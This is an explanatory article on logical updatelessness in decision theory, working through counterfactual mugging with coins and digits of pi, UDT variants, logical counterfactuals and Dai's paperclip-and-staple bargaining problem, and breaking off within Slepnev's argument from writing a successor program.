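# Logical updatelessness and counterfactual mugging on logical coins

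## Choosing in advance, and being unsure of mathematics

Logical updatelessness is a property that some decision theorists would like an ideal agent to have. An agent with this property follows the plan that looked best before it worked out certain mathematical facts, even where the answers mean that the plan leaves it worse off. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent, such as a person or a computer program, should choose given what it believes and wants. It grew out of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists logical updatelessness among the field's open problems. UDT relies on the standard Bayesian account of probability, which does not handle uncertainty about mathematics well.

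The stock example for choosing in advance is a coin toss that has already gone against the agent, and the one for being unsure of mathematics is a digit of pi that nobody has computed.

### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, imagined a visit from Omega, a being whose honesty is beyond doubt. Omega says that it has just tossed a fair coin and is asking for $100 because the coin came up tails. Had it come up heads, Omega would have paid $10,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the $100 on tails. Omega is a predictor, which in this literature means a being that knows or can compute what an agent would do in a given situation, even one that never arises. The offer will not come again, and paying changes nothing else in the world.

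Before the toss, someone who would pay on tails has a 1/2 chance of losing $100 and a 1/2 chance of gaining $10,000, so the expected value is −$50 + $5,000 = $4,950. Someone who would refuse gets nothing either way.

After the toss, the same person faces a different calculation. A prior is the set of probabilities that an agent holds before seeing some piece of evidence. The textbook way to revise a prior is conditioning, in which the agent removes every possibility that the evidence excludes and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1. Here, the person learns that the coin landed tails and removes heads, so the probability of tails goes from 1/2 to 1.

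| | On tails | On heads | Expected value before the toss | Expected value after conditioning on tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Would refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that conditions therefore refuses, and Omega would have foreseen this and given it nothing on heads. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) observes that agents behave this way under the two most popular decision theories: causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would bring about, and evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it would be evidence for.

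With some warning, the person could have bound themselves to pay. Nesov's example is a contract with a third party under which the person forfeits $1,000 if they don't give Omega the $100. But Omega arrives unannounced, after the coin toss, so the question is whether the person should act as they would have bound themselves to act.

One reader of Nesov's post defended paying by imagining the other outcome of the toss, in which Omega says that it would have handed over $10,000 but predicted that the person would refuse a request for $100. Anyone told this would wish to have been the sort of person who pays, and before the toss the two visits were equally likely. Another reader objected that the coin has already landed, the person has lost, and there is no later round in which a reputation for paying could earn anything. Nesov stipulated that the coin is deterministic, so that even if quantum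 mechanics describes many parallel worlds, the coin lands the same way in nearly all of them. This means no sizeable population of counterparts receives the $10,000, and the benefit of paying is purely counterfactual.

People's intuitions differ on whether to pay. A summary of the problem on LessWrong, the discussion forum where much of this work first appeared, reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that most people say they would pay if Omega often made such offers. This is weak support for paying in the original case, because an agent who meets Omega often will collect money on some of the visits.

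### Choosing a policy

Dai's answer is to change what the agent chooses. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every observation the agent might make. In the mugging, the only part of the policy that matters is its entry for "Omega says tails and asks for $100". Write P(w) for the prior probability of a possible world w, and U(f, w) for how well things go in w for an agent with policy f. The updateless agent scores each policy by

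EU(f) = Σ_w P(w) · U(f, w)

and adopts the policy f* with the highest score. When an observation o arrives, it looks up f*(o) and does that. An agent that conditions waits for o, and then scores each action a by

EU(a | o) = Σ_w P(w | o) · U(a, w).

The two formulas differ in their weights, which keep their initial values in the first and change with every observation in the second. In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister (2011) states that the agent does the whole calculation before any input arrives and afterwards only needs to remember the result.

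This also settles a puzzle raised in *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a 2009 LessWrong post, which asks where the 1/2 in the expected-value calculation comes from if the agent already knows the coin landed tails. It comes from the prior, because an updateless agent knows how the coin landed but does not use that knowledge to reweigh the two worlds.

The prior probability of heads need not be exactly 1/2. If it is q, paying is the better policy whenever $10,000 × q exceeds $100 × (1 − q), which holds for any q above 1/101, or just under 1 percent. Omega need not be perfect either. If q is 1/2 and Omega predicts correctly with probability r, a policy of paying is worth $5,000r − $50 and a policy of refusing is worth $5,000(1 − r), so paying is better once r passes 50.5 percent. The decision still depends on the agent's prior, and an agent whose prior already made tails certain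 would refuse while being perfectly updateless.

A commenter on Nesov's post made this point by inventing No-mega, an equally honest being who gives $10,000 to those who would *refuse* Omega. Suppose an agent knows that it will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. With the figures above, a policy of paying Omega has an expected value of $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. The usual statement of the problem therefore stipulates that Omega is the one who appeared and that the agent has no special reason to expect No-mega. The example also shows that whether updatelessness recommends paying depends on the agent's prior.

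An updateless agent still uses what it observes, because its policy can prescribe different actions for different observations, and the best policy usually does. In Dai's example, someone draws balls one at a time from an urn of five red and five white balls, and the agent states the probability that the next ball is red. The agent earns a standard score that rewards accurate probabilities. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders of drawing is to state the share of red balls among those that remain, which is exactly what an agent that conditions would say. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* describes conditioning as good enough when an agent's payoff depends only on what it does given the observations it actually makes. Choosing a policy in advance can give a different answer from conditioning when the payoff also depends on what the agent would have done given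 other observations.

An updateless agent refuses to pay blackmail and keeps its money. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a researcher who can predict a trading program and threatens the market with a computer virus. The virus will cost the program at least $150 million unless it pays $100 million within a day. The researcher would also lose from the crash, so they release the virus only when confident that the program will pay. A program that reasons from the observation that the virus is out will pay, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million, and this is why it gets blackmailed. A program that compares policies refuses, even if it somehow sees the virus, because the researcher never threatens a program that would refuse.

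Soares and Fallenstein also argue more generally that a policy-chooser does better than an agent that conditions wherever the two differ, because a policy-chooser can always choose to act as if it had conditioned on everything, while an agent that conditions cannot always act like a policy-chooser. The argument is sound if "better" means higher expected value by the prior. It won't persuade someone who, having seen tails, judges the choice by what can still happen, because by that measure paying just leaves the agent $100 poorer. Much of the dispute over updatelessness, logical or otherwise, is about which of these two measures an agent should care about.

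Dai's first version of UDT held the prior fixed and picked the best action for the current observation alone, rather than choosing a whole policy. Demski and colleagues explain how this can go wrong. An agent must press a red or a green button. It then loses its memory of the press, learns that this is the second round, and presses again. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and otherwise nothing. If it expects its other choice to be red, then red is the better choice now, so it can get stuck with $5. Dai's revised version, UDT 1.1, optimises the actions for all observations together and chooses green both times. In the mugging with a coin the two versions agree, because only one entry in the policy matters.

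### Agents that would not rewrite themselves

A further reason for choosing policies is that an agent that conditions on what it learns would change how it decides if it could. Before the toss, such an agent, knowing Omega's offer and its own code, can do the first sum and see that it will refuse on tails, which costs it $4,950 in expectation. By its own way of deciding, it would therefore give up to that amount for a modification that forces it to pay.

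A reflectively stable agent lacks this defect, meaning that it would not choose to replace its own decision rule with another. Soares and Fallenstein show that causal decision theory is not reflectively stable and that self-modification only partly fixes the problem. A causal agent will rewrite itself to do well in predictor problems that begin after the rewrite. But it sees no gain in doing so for a problem that has already begun, such as one where the predictor uses a copy of the agent's original code, because nothing it does now can affect that copy.

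Demski and colleagues give a short proof that UDT 1.1 is stable. They assume that a policy's expected utility depends only on the behaviour it produces. For any policy that involves self-modification, some other policy produces the same outward behaviour without it, and so has the same expected utility. No self-modifying policy can therefore do strictly better than every policy that leaves the agent unmodified. They find the theorem unsatisfying because it covers an agent that settles every choice in one enormous calculation and never has to trust a later self to think of something new. Real agents do much of their thinking, including some mathematics, after a situation has arisen.

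### Uncertainty about mathematics

Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, considers the digit of pi at position 10^100, which nobody has the computing power to find in a reasonable time. Most people, if pressed, would give each of the ten digits a probability of about 1/10, and so a probability of 1/2 to the digit being even. But the digit isn't random, because the definition of pi already determines it.

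This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a statement that follows from what one already accepts, though one has not worked it out. Unlike the coin, the digit can be settled by computation alone, without looking at the world. Demski and Garrabrant describe an imaginary game-player whose mind, unlike any real reasoner's, is large enough to hold the entire game. Such a player can be unsure which game he is playing, but never how a given game will respond to a given move.

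It is sensible for such a reasoner to assign 1/2. It has no information that favours even over odd, and if it offered lopsided odds on one distant digit after another, a bettor who also could not compute the digits would expect to profit. Mathematicians have not proved that the ten digits occur equally often in pi, so expecting an even split is itself an unproven judgement. Such judgements can be fine-grained. Yuan notes that before any testing, a large number N has a chance of about 1/ln N of being prime, which for a number near 10^100 is about 1 in 230. Seeing from the last digit that the number is odd raises the chance to about 1 in 115, although the reasoner has only computed a little further and has learned nothing about the world.

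Ordinary probability theory has no room for this. Call an assignment of probabilities to mathematical statements coherent if it obeys three rules, which Yuan gives as follows:

- a trivially true statement has probability 1;
- equivalent statements have equal probabilities;
- for any statements A and B, P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

Any statement provable from a set of axioms for arithmetic is equivalent, given those axioms, to a trivial truth. If the axioms have probability 1, the second rule gives the statement the same probability as a trivial truth, which is 1 by the first rule. A coherent probability therefore gives every theorem probability 1, however long its shortest proof. A finite computation settles the parity of any given digit of pi, so either "it is even" or "it is odd" is a theorem, and the coherent probability of "even" is 1 or 0, not 1/2.

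A coherent reasoner is logically omniscient, meaning that it is certain of every logical consequence of what it accepts. It can still be unsure of statements that its axioms leave open. For instance, a reasoner that accepts the usual axioms of arithmetic may be unsure whether they are consistent, and can then learn that they are and condition on it. But it cannot become more confident in a theorem by thinking longer, as people do in mathematics.

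The statistician Leonard Savage, who built one of the standard theories of personal probability, saw the problem in his own work. In 1967 he remarked that a person who had to bet on a remote digit of pi could comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit first, even if the computing cost more than the prize. He thought some departures from the theory were inevitable and some "even laudable", and he asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking or whether trying to do so would end in paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking took up the question and judged the difficulty to be entirely general.

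The usual defence of coherence is that an incoherent bettor will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. Someone who assigns probability 1/2 to "even" can be exploited this way, but only by an opponent who has computed the digit. *How to apply Rates of Incoherence to Uncertainty about Logic and Mathematics* (2019) proposes tolerating this incoherence and measuring its size. Other responses drop the requirement that the agent have a probability for every logical combination of the statements it considers, or weaken coherence so that it requires only avoiding sure losses to opponents with limited computing power. The priors over mathematical sentences discussed later use the last approach.

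Dai also had to deal with uncertainty about mathematics, because predicting what Omega will do means predicting the output of a program. He noted that his agent is not logically omniscient, and gave it a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies probabilities for the consequences of each choice, as a placeholder until someone solves the problem. McAllister points out that Dai never specifies how the subroutine works. This hardly matters with a physical coin, because the prior gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each, and those probabilities don't change. If Omega uses the parity of a distant digit of pi instead, the 1/2 has to come from the agent's ignorance of the digit, which ends as soon as the agent computes it.

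## Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi

Nesov replaced the coin with a digit of pi in September 2009, in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. Omega says it has just found out that the 10,000th digit of pi after the decimal point is 8, which is true, and asks for $100 because 8 is even. Had the digit been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000, but only to someone who would hand over the $100 on an even digit. As with the coin, paying changes nothing else. Decision theorists call a mathematical fact used this way a logical coin, as long as the agent has not yet computed it.

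Let q be the probability that the agent gave to "odd" before it heard or computed the digit. The calculation is the same as for the coin, so a policy of paying is worth 10,100q − 100 dollars, which is again positive when q is above 1/101. An agent that has computed the digit and found that it is even gives "odd" a probability of 0, which makes the policy worth −$100. The new question is whether the agent should keep using the q it had before it did the arithmetic.

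The formula also assumes there is a fact about what the agent would have done on the other parity. With a physical coin, one can describe a consistent world in which the coin landed the other way and ask how the agent behaves there, but no consistent world has an odd 10,000th digit of pi. Nesov posed the problem partly to attack the intuition that this difference matters. He regarded the two problems as essentially the same, so that an agent should pay in both. He was less sure about humans, who may stop caring about the other case once they learn the answer, and he admitted he had changed his mind about this more than once.

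### What Omega computes

Omega could find out what the agent would have done by editing the agent's program, by running the program unedited and lying to it, or by reasoning about an impossible case. The best policy is different for each method.

Nesov had editing in mind. To explain it he moved to the next digit, the 10,001st, which is 5. Here the digit is odd, so Omega must decide whether to pay out $10,000, and that depends on what the agent would do if the digit were even. Take an agent that gives up $100 only on odd digits:

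```
if (Is_Odd(Pi(n))) then Give("$100")
```

`Pi(n)` computes the nth digit, and `Is_Odd` tests its parity. If Omega ran this program with n = 10,001, the program would hand over $100, which would tell Omega nothing about even digits. So Omega performs what Nesov calls surgery. It cuts out the parity test, which would come out true, and puts the opposite answer in its place:

```
if (false) then Give("$100")
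```

The edited program keeps its money, so Omega doesn't pay. In the original problem, Omega makes the same kind of edit to the part of the program that records how the coin landed.

When a reader asked what Omega would do with an agent that pays if it can prove a contradiction, Nesov answered that surgery introduces no contradiction, because writing a 7 where the program used to compute a digit produces a valid program that differs from the original. The difficulty is knowing which part of the program to replace. A program receives the result of a coin toss at one place, but it might compute a digit's parity in scrambled machine code, with no single expression for Omega to replace. Nesov answered that when an agent considers what it would do if the digit were even, the question refers to some part of the agent's knowledge, and Omega should change that part. He did not give a procedure for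 finding it.

In the thread under Nesov's post, Dai suggested that an agent facing such an Omega is really uncertain about its own source code. Suppose its parity test returns "even". Either the digit is even and the agent is the original, or the digit is odd and the agent is the copy that Omega has edited. The test would return "even" in both cases, so the agent should still assign each a probability of 1/2, and paying is still worth $4,950 in expectation. Dai had not worked out the details, and the argument works only if Omega's edit affects every method the agent has of checking the digit. But if it holds, even an agent that conditions on all its own calculations will pay. The agent can still believe that the digit could not have been otherwise, as long as it doesn't know whether the digit is even or odd. This version of the problem therefore doesn't require logical updatelessness.

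Omega might instead run the agent's program unmodified and tell it falsely that the digit is even. The agent's response to a given message is well defined, because Omega only has to run the program on that input. If the agent can't compute the digit, the message is its only evidence about the digit, so it is in the same position as someone told how a coin landed and should pay.

The 2009 exchange that Nesov turned into his post includes an argument that an agent able to compute the digit can do better than paying. The agent calculates the digit itself and hands over $100 only if it is odd. When the digit is even, Omega asks for the money, and the agent confirms that the digit is even and refuses. When the digit is odd, Omega simulates the agent and tells it that the digit is even, but the simulated agent calculates that the digit is odd and pays, so Omega hands over $10,000. Nesov replied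 that with his Omega, the simulated agent's calculation also comes out even after the surgery, so this policy earns nothing.

The table gives the expected value of each policy for an agent that starts at even odds and can compute the digit when Omega appears.

| Policy | Omega edits the agent's program | Omega lies to an unedited copy |
|---|---|---|
| Pay whenever asked | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Pay only if one's own calculation says "odd" | $0 | $5,000 |
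| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

The remaining possibility is that Omega neither edits nor lies, and asks what would be true if the digit had the other parity. A claim about what would be true if some mathematical falsehood were true is called a logical counterfactual, or a "counterpossible" in philosophy. A reader of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a March 2012 post by Slepnev, objected that the problem then has no definite content if the agent checks the digit. Omega needs to know whether the agent would have paid if the digit had been even and the agent had verified this, but if the digit is odd, a careful agent can't verify that it is even. The reader considered asking what the agent would do if its verification procedure malfunctioned, but thought this made the problem about doubting one's own mental faculties.

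### Whether the question has an answer

Dai had raised a broader form of this worry in 2009, in a comment on Nesov's post. He asked whether Nesov would still pay if the 10,000th digit of pi were replaced by the 10,000th positive integer, or by the number 0. If so, Omega has to work out what the agent would do if 0 were odd. If not, the digit of pi must differ in some relevant way, and the difference can't be the difficulty of the calculation, because the agent in Nesov's problem seems able to do it.

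Dai concluded that, given an agent's source code, there is no objective answer to what it would do if 1 were even or if the 10,001st digit of pi were even. Omega's answer is more or less arbitrary, since it depends on the details of Omega's own program. An agent that knew those details and expected a large enough reward would rewrite itself to get the favourable answer. Dai argued that if such problems are allowed, no decision rule is reflectively stable.

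Nesov thought the digit and the number 1 differed only in degree. The 10,000th digit of pi has little to do with most of what an agent knows, so its influence on the agent's thinking is easy to trace back to one procedure. The oddness of 1 bears on nearly everything, and changing it would take surgery that is hard to carry out or even to picture. Another participant then asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Someone who multiplies in decimal would say 38. But a machine that multiplies in binary adds 13 to 26 and never uses the product 3 × 3, so the supposition doesn't change its answer. Nesov replied "Which 3*3?", meaning that the question makes sense only if it specifies a particular part of a particular system.

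Accepting that reply means granting much of Dai's point. If Omega's verdict depends on a program's internal structure, then two programs that behave identically on every real input can get different verdicts. Demski and colleagues' proof that UDT 1.1 is reflectively stable assumes that a policy's expected utility depends only on the behaviour it produces, and this Omega violates that assumption.

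Logic alone doesn't give an objective answer either. Suppose the millionth digit of pi is odd. The axioms of arithmetic then prove this, so adding the assumption that the digit is even produces a contradiction, from which every statement follows. "If the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are therefore both theorems.

Slepnev proposed choosing between them by the length of their proofs. He took the rule from proof-based agents, which act on what they can prove about the utility that follows from each possible action. Suppose the agent's program checks the digit and pays if it is even. There is a short proof that the agent pays on an even digit, because if the digit is even, the check returns "even" and the program reaches the line that pays. Proving that the agent refuses on an even digit requires computing a million digits, finding that the digit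 is odd, and deriving the refusal from the contradiction. By Slepnev's rule, Omega should expect the agent to pay. This answers the reader who thought that verification made the problem undefined, because assuming that the digit is even also settles what the verification would return.

The rule can't endorse both answers so long as the digit is hard to compute. Short proofs that the agent pays and that it refuses would combine into a short proof that the digit isn't even, which by hypothesis doesn't exist. A reader pointed out that some mathematical facts have very short proofs, and asked why an agent should lose the money because it may be unable to arrange for an even shorter proof about its own behaviour. The reader also asked whether a logical coin has to be harder to work out than simple facts about the agent. If the "coin" were a statement such as 1 ≠ 1, no agent would ever have been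 unsure of it, and none would have bound itself to pay. Another reader noted that adding known theorems to the axioms shortens proofs, so agents that know different amounts of mathematics would disagree about what follows from the same false assumption.

Slepnev developed the idea in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), written after a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He distinguished natural logical counterfactuals from spurious ones. The proof of a spurious counterfactual simulates the agent, shows that it does not act as the proof assumed, and derives an absurdity. He also saw that the proofs of rival conclusions should be compared by their relative length, because even natural proofs are long in a complicated problem.

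### How Omega chose the digit

In a variant that Nesov describes, Omega picks the digit's position n at random. The agent doesn't know n until Omega announces it, so the random choice of n serves as a coin toss. To find out what the agent would have done, Omega replaces position 10,001 with 10,000 and lets the program compute that digit, which is even. Omega does this without supposing that mathematics is different.

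Drawing n at random removes the puzzle and the need for logical updatelessness. Even an agent that knew every digit of pi would not know n beforehand, so it would do well to adopt a policy of paying. It needs only empirical updatelessness, which means choosing a policy using a prior that ignores what the agent has observed about the world. The problem is still hard when it concerns a particular digit that nobody chose at random.

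With a particular digit, the agent has to wonder why Omega chose it. One of Nesov's readers pointed out that an Omega that already knew the 10,000th digit could reliably extract money. Nesov replied that Omega isn't trying to win, and that its decision to play doesn't depend on the digit's value. Without that stipulation, the agent's prior has to include the possibility that Omega chose the digit dishonestly. If the probability is s that Omega looked for an even digit on purpose, a policy of paying is worth 4,950(1 − s) − 100s dollars, which is positive for any s below about 98 percent. A smaller prize would lower that threshold.

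A reader of Dai's 2012 post on bargaining, described below, made similar distinctions. In this reader's view, the agent should keep to the bargain if Omega uses a quantum coin to pick a position between 1 and 84 and then looks up the digit. If Omega instead searched for a roundish position whose digit has the parity it wants, whether to keep to the bargain depends on Omega's motives, unless a quantum coin also decided which parity to search for. In the discussion of Slepnev's post, another participant suggested that any demonstrably honest attempt at randomness would be enough. Omega could toss a coin to decide whether to bet on "odd" or "even", or could choose the winning digits for a reason unrelated to pi. The agent should then treat the outcome as random, even for the tenth digit.

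When the choice isn't random, the agent's probability has to come from its ignorance of the mathematics, and that probability need not be 1/2. *The Many Counterfactuals of Counterfactual Mugging* illustrates this with the first digit of 2 to the power 65,536. Omega shows the agent its source code and asks for $10 because the digit, 2, is even. Had the digit been odd, Omega would have paid $9 to an agent that it predicted would hand over the $10.

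The agent first compares paying with not paying in the actual world, where paying only costs it $10. It then has to work out what would happen if the number began with an odd digit. The agent can't work this out from Omega's source code, since for all it knows, Omega would not exist in that case or would not offer the game. If the game does still take place, the Omega in that imagined world considers what the agent would do if the digit were even. The bargain makes sense if the even case that this Omega considers is the actual world. The agent also has to decide how much weight to give the even and odd cases, and it can't do so by reasoning from within either one, because there the digit's parity is already certain.

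The post's answer is to use the probability the agent would have assigned if it hadn't known the digit. The leading digits of large numbers like this one tend to follow Benford's law, under which low digits are more common than high ones and an even first digit has a probability of 39.11 percent. Paying is then worth 0.6089 × $9 − 0.3911 × $10, or about $1.57, so the agent should pay. If even and odd were equally likely, paying would be worth minus 50 cents, and the agent should refuse. A commenter added that if Omega might equally have chosen a digit of pi, the agent would have to mix in a uniform distribution.

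### A bargain over the millionth digit

Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (March 2012) keeps the logical coin but drops the prediction. You are a paperclip maximiser, an agent whose only goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. Omega tells you that it has calculated the millionth digit of pi and found that it is odd, so it has given you control of a universe that can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. If the digit had been even, Omega would have made a universe that can produce either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples, and given control of it to a staple maximiser. You check the digit and confirm that it is odd.

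A staple maximiser now asks you to hand over control. It argues that before you knew the digit, you would have wanted a deal in which whoever got control would give it to the other.

| | Digit odd (paperclip maximiser has control) | Digit even (staple maximiser has control) |
|---|---|---|
| Each keeps control | 10^10 paperclips | 10^10 staples |
| Each hands it over | 10^20 staples | 10^20 paperclips |

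If the digit is equally likely to be odd or even, the deal gives the paperclip maximiser an expected 5 × 10^19 paperclips, compared with 5 × 10^9 without it, and the staple maximiser gains just as much in staples. But the digit is odd, so handing over control would leave the universe with no paperclips.

Dai thought either answer led to a problem. If the staple maximiser is right, you should keep to deals you would have made before you learned facts you now know, and it isn't clear where to stop. Should you also keep to deals you would have made before you knew that the first digit of pi was odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2? If the staple maximiser is wrong, does this mean you should also have refused the exchange before you knew the digit?

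Omega only computes a digit and hands out a universe, without predicting anyone's behaviour, so Dai could state the problem without saying how Omega evaluates an impossible case. Slepnev doubted that this was a real advantage, because judging whether the offer is fair requires considering how the staple maximiser would regard you in the impossible world where it has control. That is much like asking how Omega would regard you if the digit were different. Dai answered that this assessment is part of the solution, not the problem. He was right that his problem is well posed, but the agent still has to deal with the difficulty of the impossible case when deciding what to do.

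The deal also depends on whether the staple maximiser would have handed over control itself. One reply said there is no point in trading with an unknown algorithm. How confident you need to be depends on the stakes, which are enormous here. If a staple maximiser in control would give it up with probability r to a counterpart that would do the same, and never to any other, then a policy of handing over control is better according to the prior whenever r exceeds one in 10^10.

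In the debate under Dai's post, one participant first argued that you should keep control. On this view, you might have found yourself in either outcome of a coin toss, but a mathematical fact determines which worlds exist at all, so the even world has no value. Both agents can compute the digit, after which the staple maximiser has nothing to offer. Dai asked whether the participant, before being able to compute the digit, would refuse a chance to become an agent that later hands over control. This is a form of the argument from designing a successor, which is the basis of the main case for logical updatelessness. The participant changed sides and then changed back, observing that learning the digit seems to make an agent worse off whichever way it comes out. They did not reach agreement, and both said they were confused about the problem.

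Someone else suggested a different reason for the paperclip maximiser to give up control. Omega presumably plays this game in a great many parallel universes, and in about half of them the roles are reversed. The trade is then between agents that really exist, and the argument doesn't rely on the digit of pi. The same person noticed that this argument fails if what the agent wants is tied to the digit, as with an agent that values pieces of paper stating that the millionth digit of pi is odd.

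Dai also described a case closer to ordinary life, in which two people negotiate over the goals of an AI they are building together. They don't yet know how capable it will be, or how efficiently it could serve each of them. They could agree now on a fixed weighting of their goals, which will probably look wrong once they learn these facts, or they could have the AI work out a fair weighting when it knows more. By the staple maximiser's reasoning, they should bargain as if they knew even less than they do.

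A card game removes Omega in another way. Alice draws a high or low card with equal chance and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that the card is high. Bob does best by being honest, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, she loses nothing by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can tell that any hidden card is high, so she loses $1 half the time, an average of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses only 25 cents each time. Hiding a low card is like paying Omega, because she loses 25 cents now in order to lose less when her card is high. Her average losses are the same if a computer deals the card by a fixed rule that neither player can predict. Bob only has to think about Alice's strategy, and nobody has to say what would follow if the rule had given a different result. This makes updateless play look ordinary, but Alice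 learns her card by looking at it, so the game leaves open what she should do about facts she works out for herself.

### Paying on either parity

The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, a variant of the mugging, makes the case for paying look stronger. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays ends up with $9,900 either way, and one that never pays gets nothing. The policy of paying is therefore better however the coin lands, not just on average as in the original mugging.

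A LessWrong post from September 2020 applied this to logical uncertainty. Omega tells the agent the 10,000th digit of pi, asks for $100 whatever the parity, and pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would pay on being told the opposite parity. Omega predicts how the agent would respond to a message, and an agent can receive a message that describes an impossible situation. The post argued that making sense of this case is really no different from making sense of the physical one, since a coin in a deterministic universe could not have landed differently either. It took this as a reason to pay in Nesov's problem too.

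The argument is weak where it moves from the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma back to Nesov's problem. Someone who cares only about how things actually turn out can pay in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, because a policy of paying leaves them $9,900 richer in the actual case. They can still refuse in Nesov's problem, where the same policy leaves them $100 poorer. An evidential agent might pay in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma without being updateless, if it takes its choice on one parity as strong enough evidence of its choice on the other.

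An agent that can compute the digit can also get more than $9,900, by paying only when Omega's message contradicts its own calculation. Omega tells the agent the truth, so the agent keeps its $100. Omega predicts what the agent would do after a false message, and the agent would pay in that case, so it collects the full $10,000. Always paying is the best policy only for an agent that can't check Omega's message, and such an agent has no calculation of its own to disregard.

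## What logical updatelessness requires, and the main argument for it

After computing the digit, a logically updateless agent looks up what its policy prescribes for that result. It does not use the result to reconsider which policy is best.

Benson-Tilsen, in *Open problem*, reaches this idea by taking the definition of empirical updatelessness and putting the results of computations in the place of observations. Write o for what the agent has observed, c for the results of its own computations, and P₀ for the prior it started with. A policy f now gives an action f(o, c) for every combination of observations and results. The logically updateless agent adopts the policy f* with the highest value of

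EU(f) = Σ_w P₀(w) · U(f, w),

where the worlds w include some in which the digit is odd and some in which it is even, although one kind is impossible. Once it has computed c, it does f*(o, c). An agent that is only empirically updateless replaces P₀(w) with P₀(w | c) as soon as it has computed c, and then chooses a policy again with the new weights. If it finds that the digit is even, every world with an odd digit gets a weight of 0, and the $10,000 drops out of the sum.

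| Agent | Mugging with a coin, after seeing tails | Mugging with a digit, after computing "even" |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on everything | Refuses | Refuses |
| Empirically updateless only | Pays | Refuses |
| Empirically and logically updateless | Pays | Pays |

An agent can be logically updateless only about facts that its prior P₀ leaves open. Benson-Tilsen allows the prior to have some mathematics built in. The agent will refuse to pay in a mugging over those facts, but this does no harm because no earlier version of the agent was ignorant of them. Refusing becomes a problem when the mugging is over facts that the agent learns later.

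An agent that has never computed the digit will also pay Omega, but this doesn't make it logically updateless. Its probability for "odd" is still 1/2, so it needs only empirical updatelessness to pay. *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, a 2016 post, compares such a "dumb" agent with a "smart" one that knows the digit and counts only the universes consistent with it. Both use UDT, but only the dumb one pays. UDT requires an agent to consider the consequences of each of its possible actions, but not to consider worlds in which pi has different digits.

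A logically updateless agent does not avoid computing. The LessWrong post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* described updateless agents as scared of information. Yudkowsky commented that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because when it learns something, it reacts in the way its past self would have wanted. The post's author agreed and said the description was only a caricature for lay readers.

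### The same digit in a bet and in a mugging

Suppose someone offers the agent a bet on the digit, with no predictor involved. The agent wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Accepting without computing is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. Computing first and accepting only if the digit is odd is worth ½ × $10,000 = $5,000. Half the time the computation saves the agent $100, so it is worth doing if it costs less than $50.

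The mugging has the same two payoffs, but the agent's choices enter differently. Let a_odd be 1 if the agent says yes after computing that the digit is odd, and 0 if it says no. Let a_even be the same for an even digit. The expected values are then:

- straight bet: ½ × 10,000 × a_odd − ½ × 100 × a_even
- mugging: ½ × 10,000 × a_even − ½ × 100 × a_even

In the straight bet, the agent can say yes to one parity and no to the other, so it should. In the mugging, its answer on an even digit determines both the loss and the prize. If it uses its knowledge to avoid the $100 loss, it also gives up the $10,000, and its expected value falls from $4,950 to zero. This assumes that Omega considers what the agent would do if it had computed the digit and found it even, rather than lying to an unedited copy of the agent.

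If an agent faces both offers on the same digit, it can use what it knows in one and disregard it in the other.

| Agent | Straight bet | Mugging | Total expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never computes the digit | $4,950 | $4,950 | $9,900 |
| Computes it and always acts on the result | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Computes it and is logically updateless | $5,000 | $4,950 | $9,950 |

Slepnev made this pair of answers a requirement in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, and found that a fixed prior doesn't guarantee that an agent will give them. An agent that gives the two parities equal weight, and can only answer "accept" or "decline", will accept the straight bet without computing the digit, because accepting is worth $4,950 by its prior. His solution, taken from Dai's later proposal UDT2, is to have the agent choose which program to run next instead of which answer to return.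 The agent can then choose "compute the digit and accept if it is odd", which is worth $5,000 by the same prior. Slepnev called the resulting algorithm UDT 1.5.

### Writing a program that will know more

The main argument for logical updatelessness came out of a chat between Slepnev and Dai. Slepnev posted it in the thread under *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, then in a separate post, *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, which he introduced as speculative and probably confused. The argument starts from the principle that a good decision theory does whatever it would have precommitted to doing. Slepnev suggested that precommitting is much like writing a program to act in one's place.

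1. An AI has to write a program that will face the mugging with the millionth digit of pi. The AI can't compute the digit, but the program will have all the computing power it needs. The AI receives whatever the program earns.
2. All that matters about the program is whether it pays when Omega asks, so writing it comes down to choosing one bit.
3. Choosing "pay" amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that gives each parity a probability of 1/2 accepts.
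4. If the AI would itself refuse after computing the digit, it would be acting against the program it would have written.
5. The AI should therefore pay, even when the digit has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

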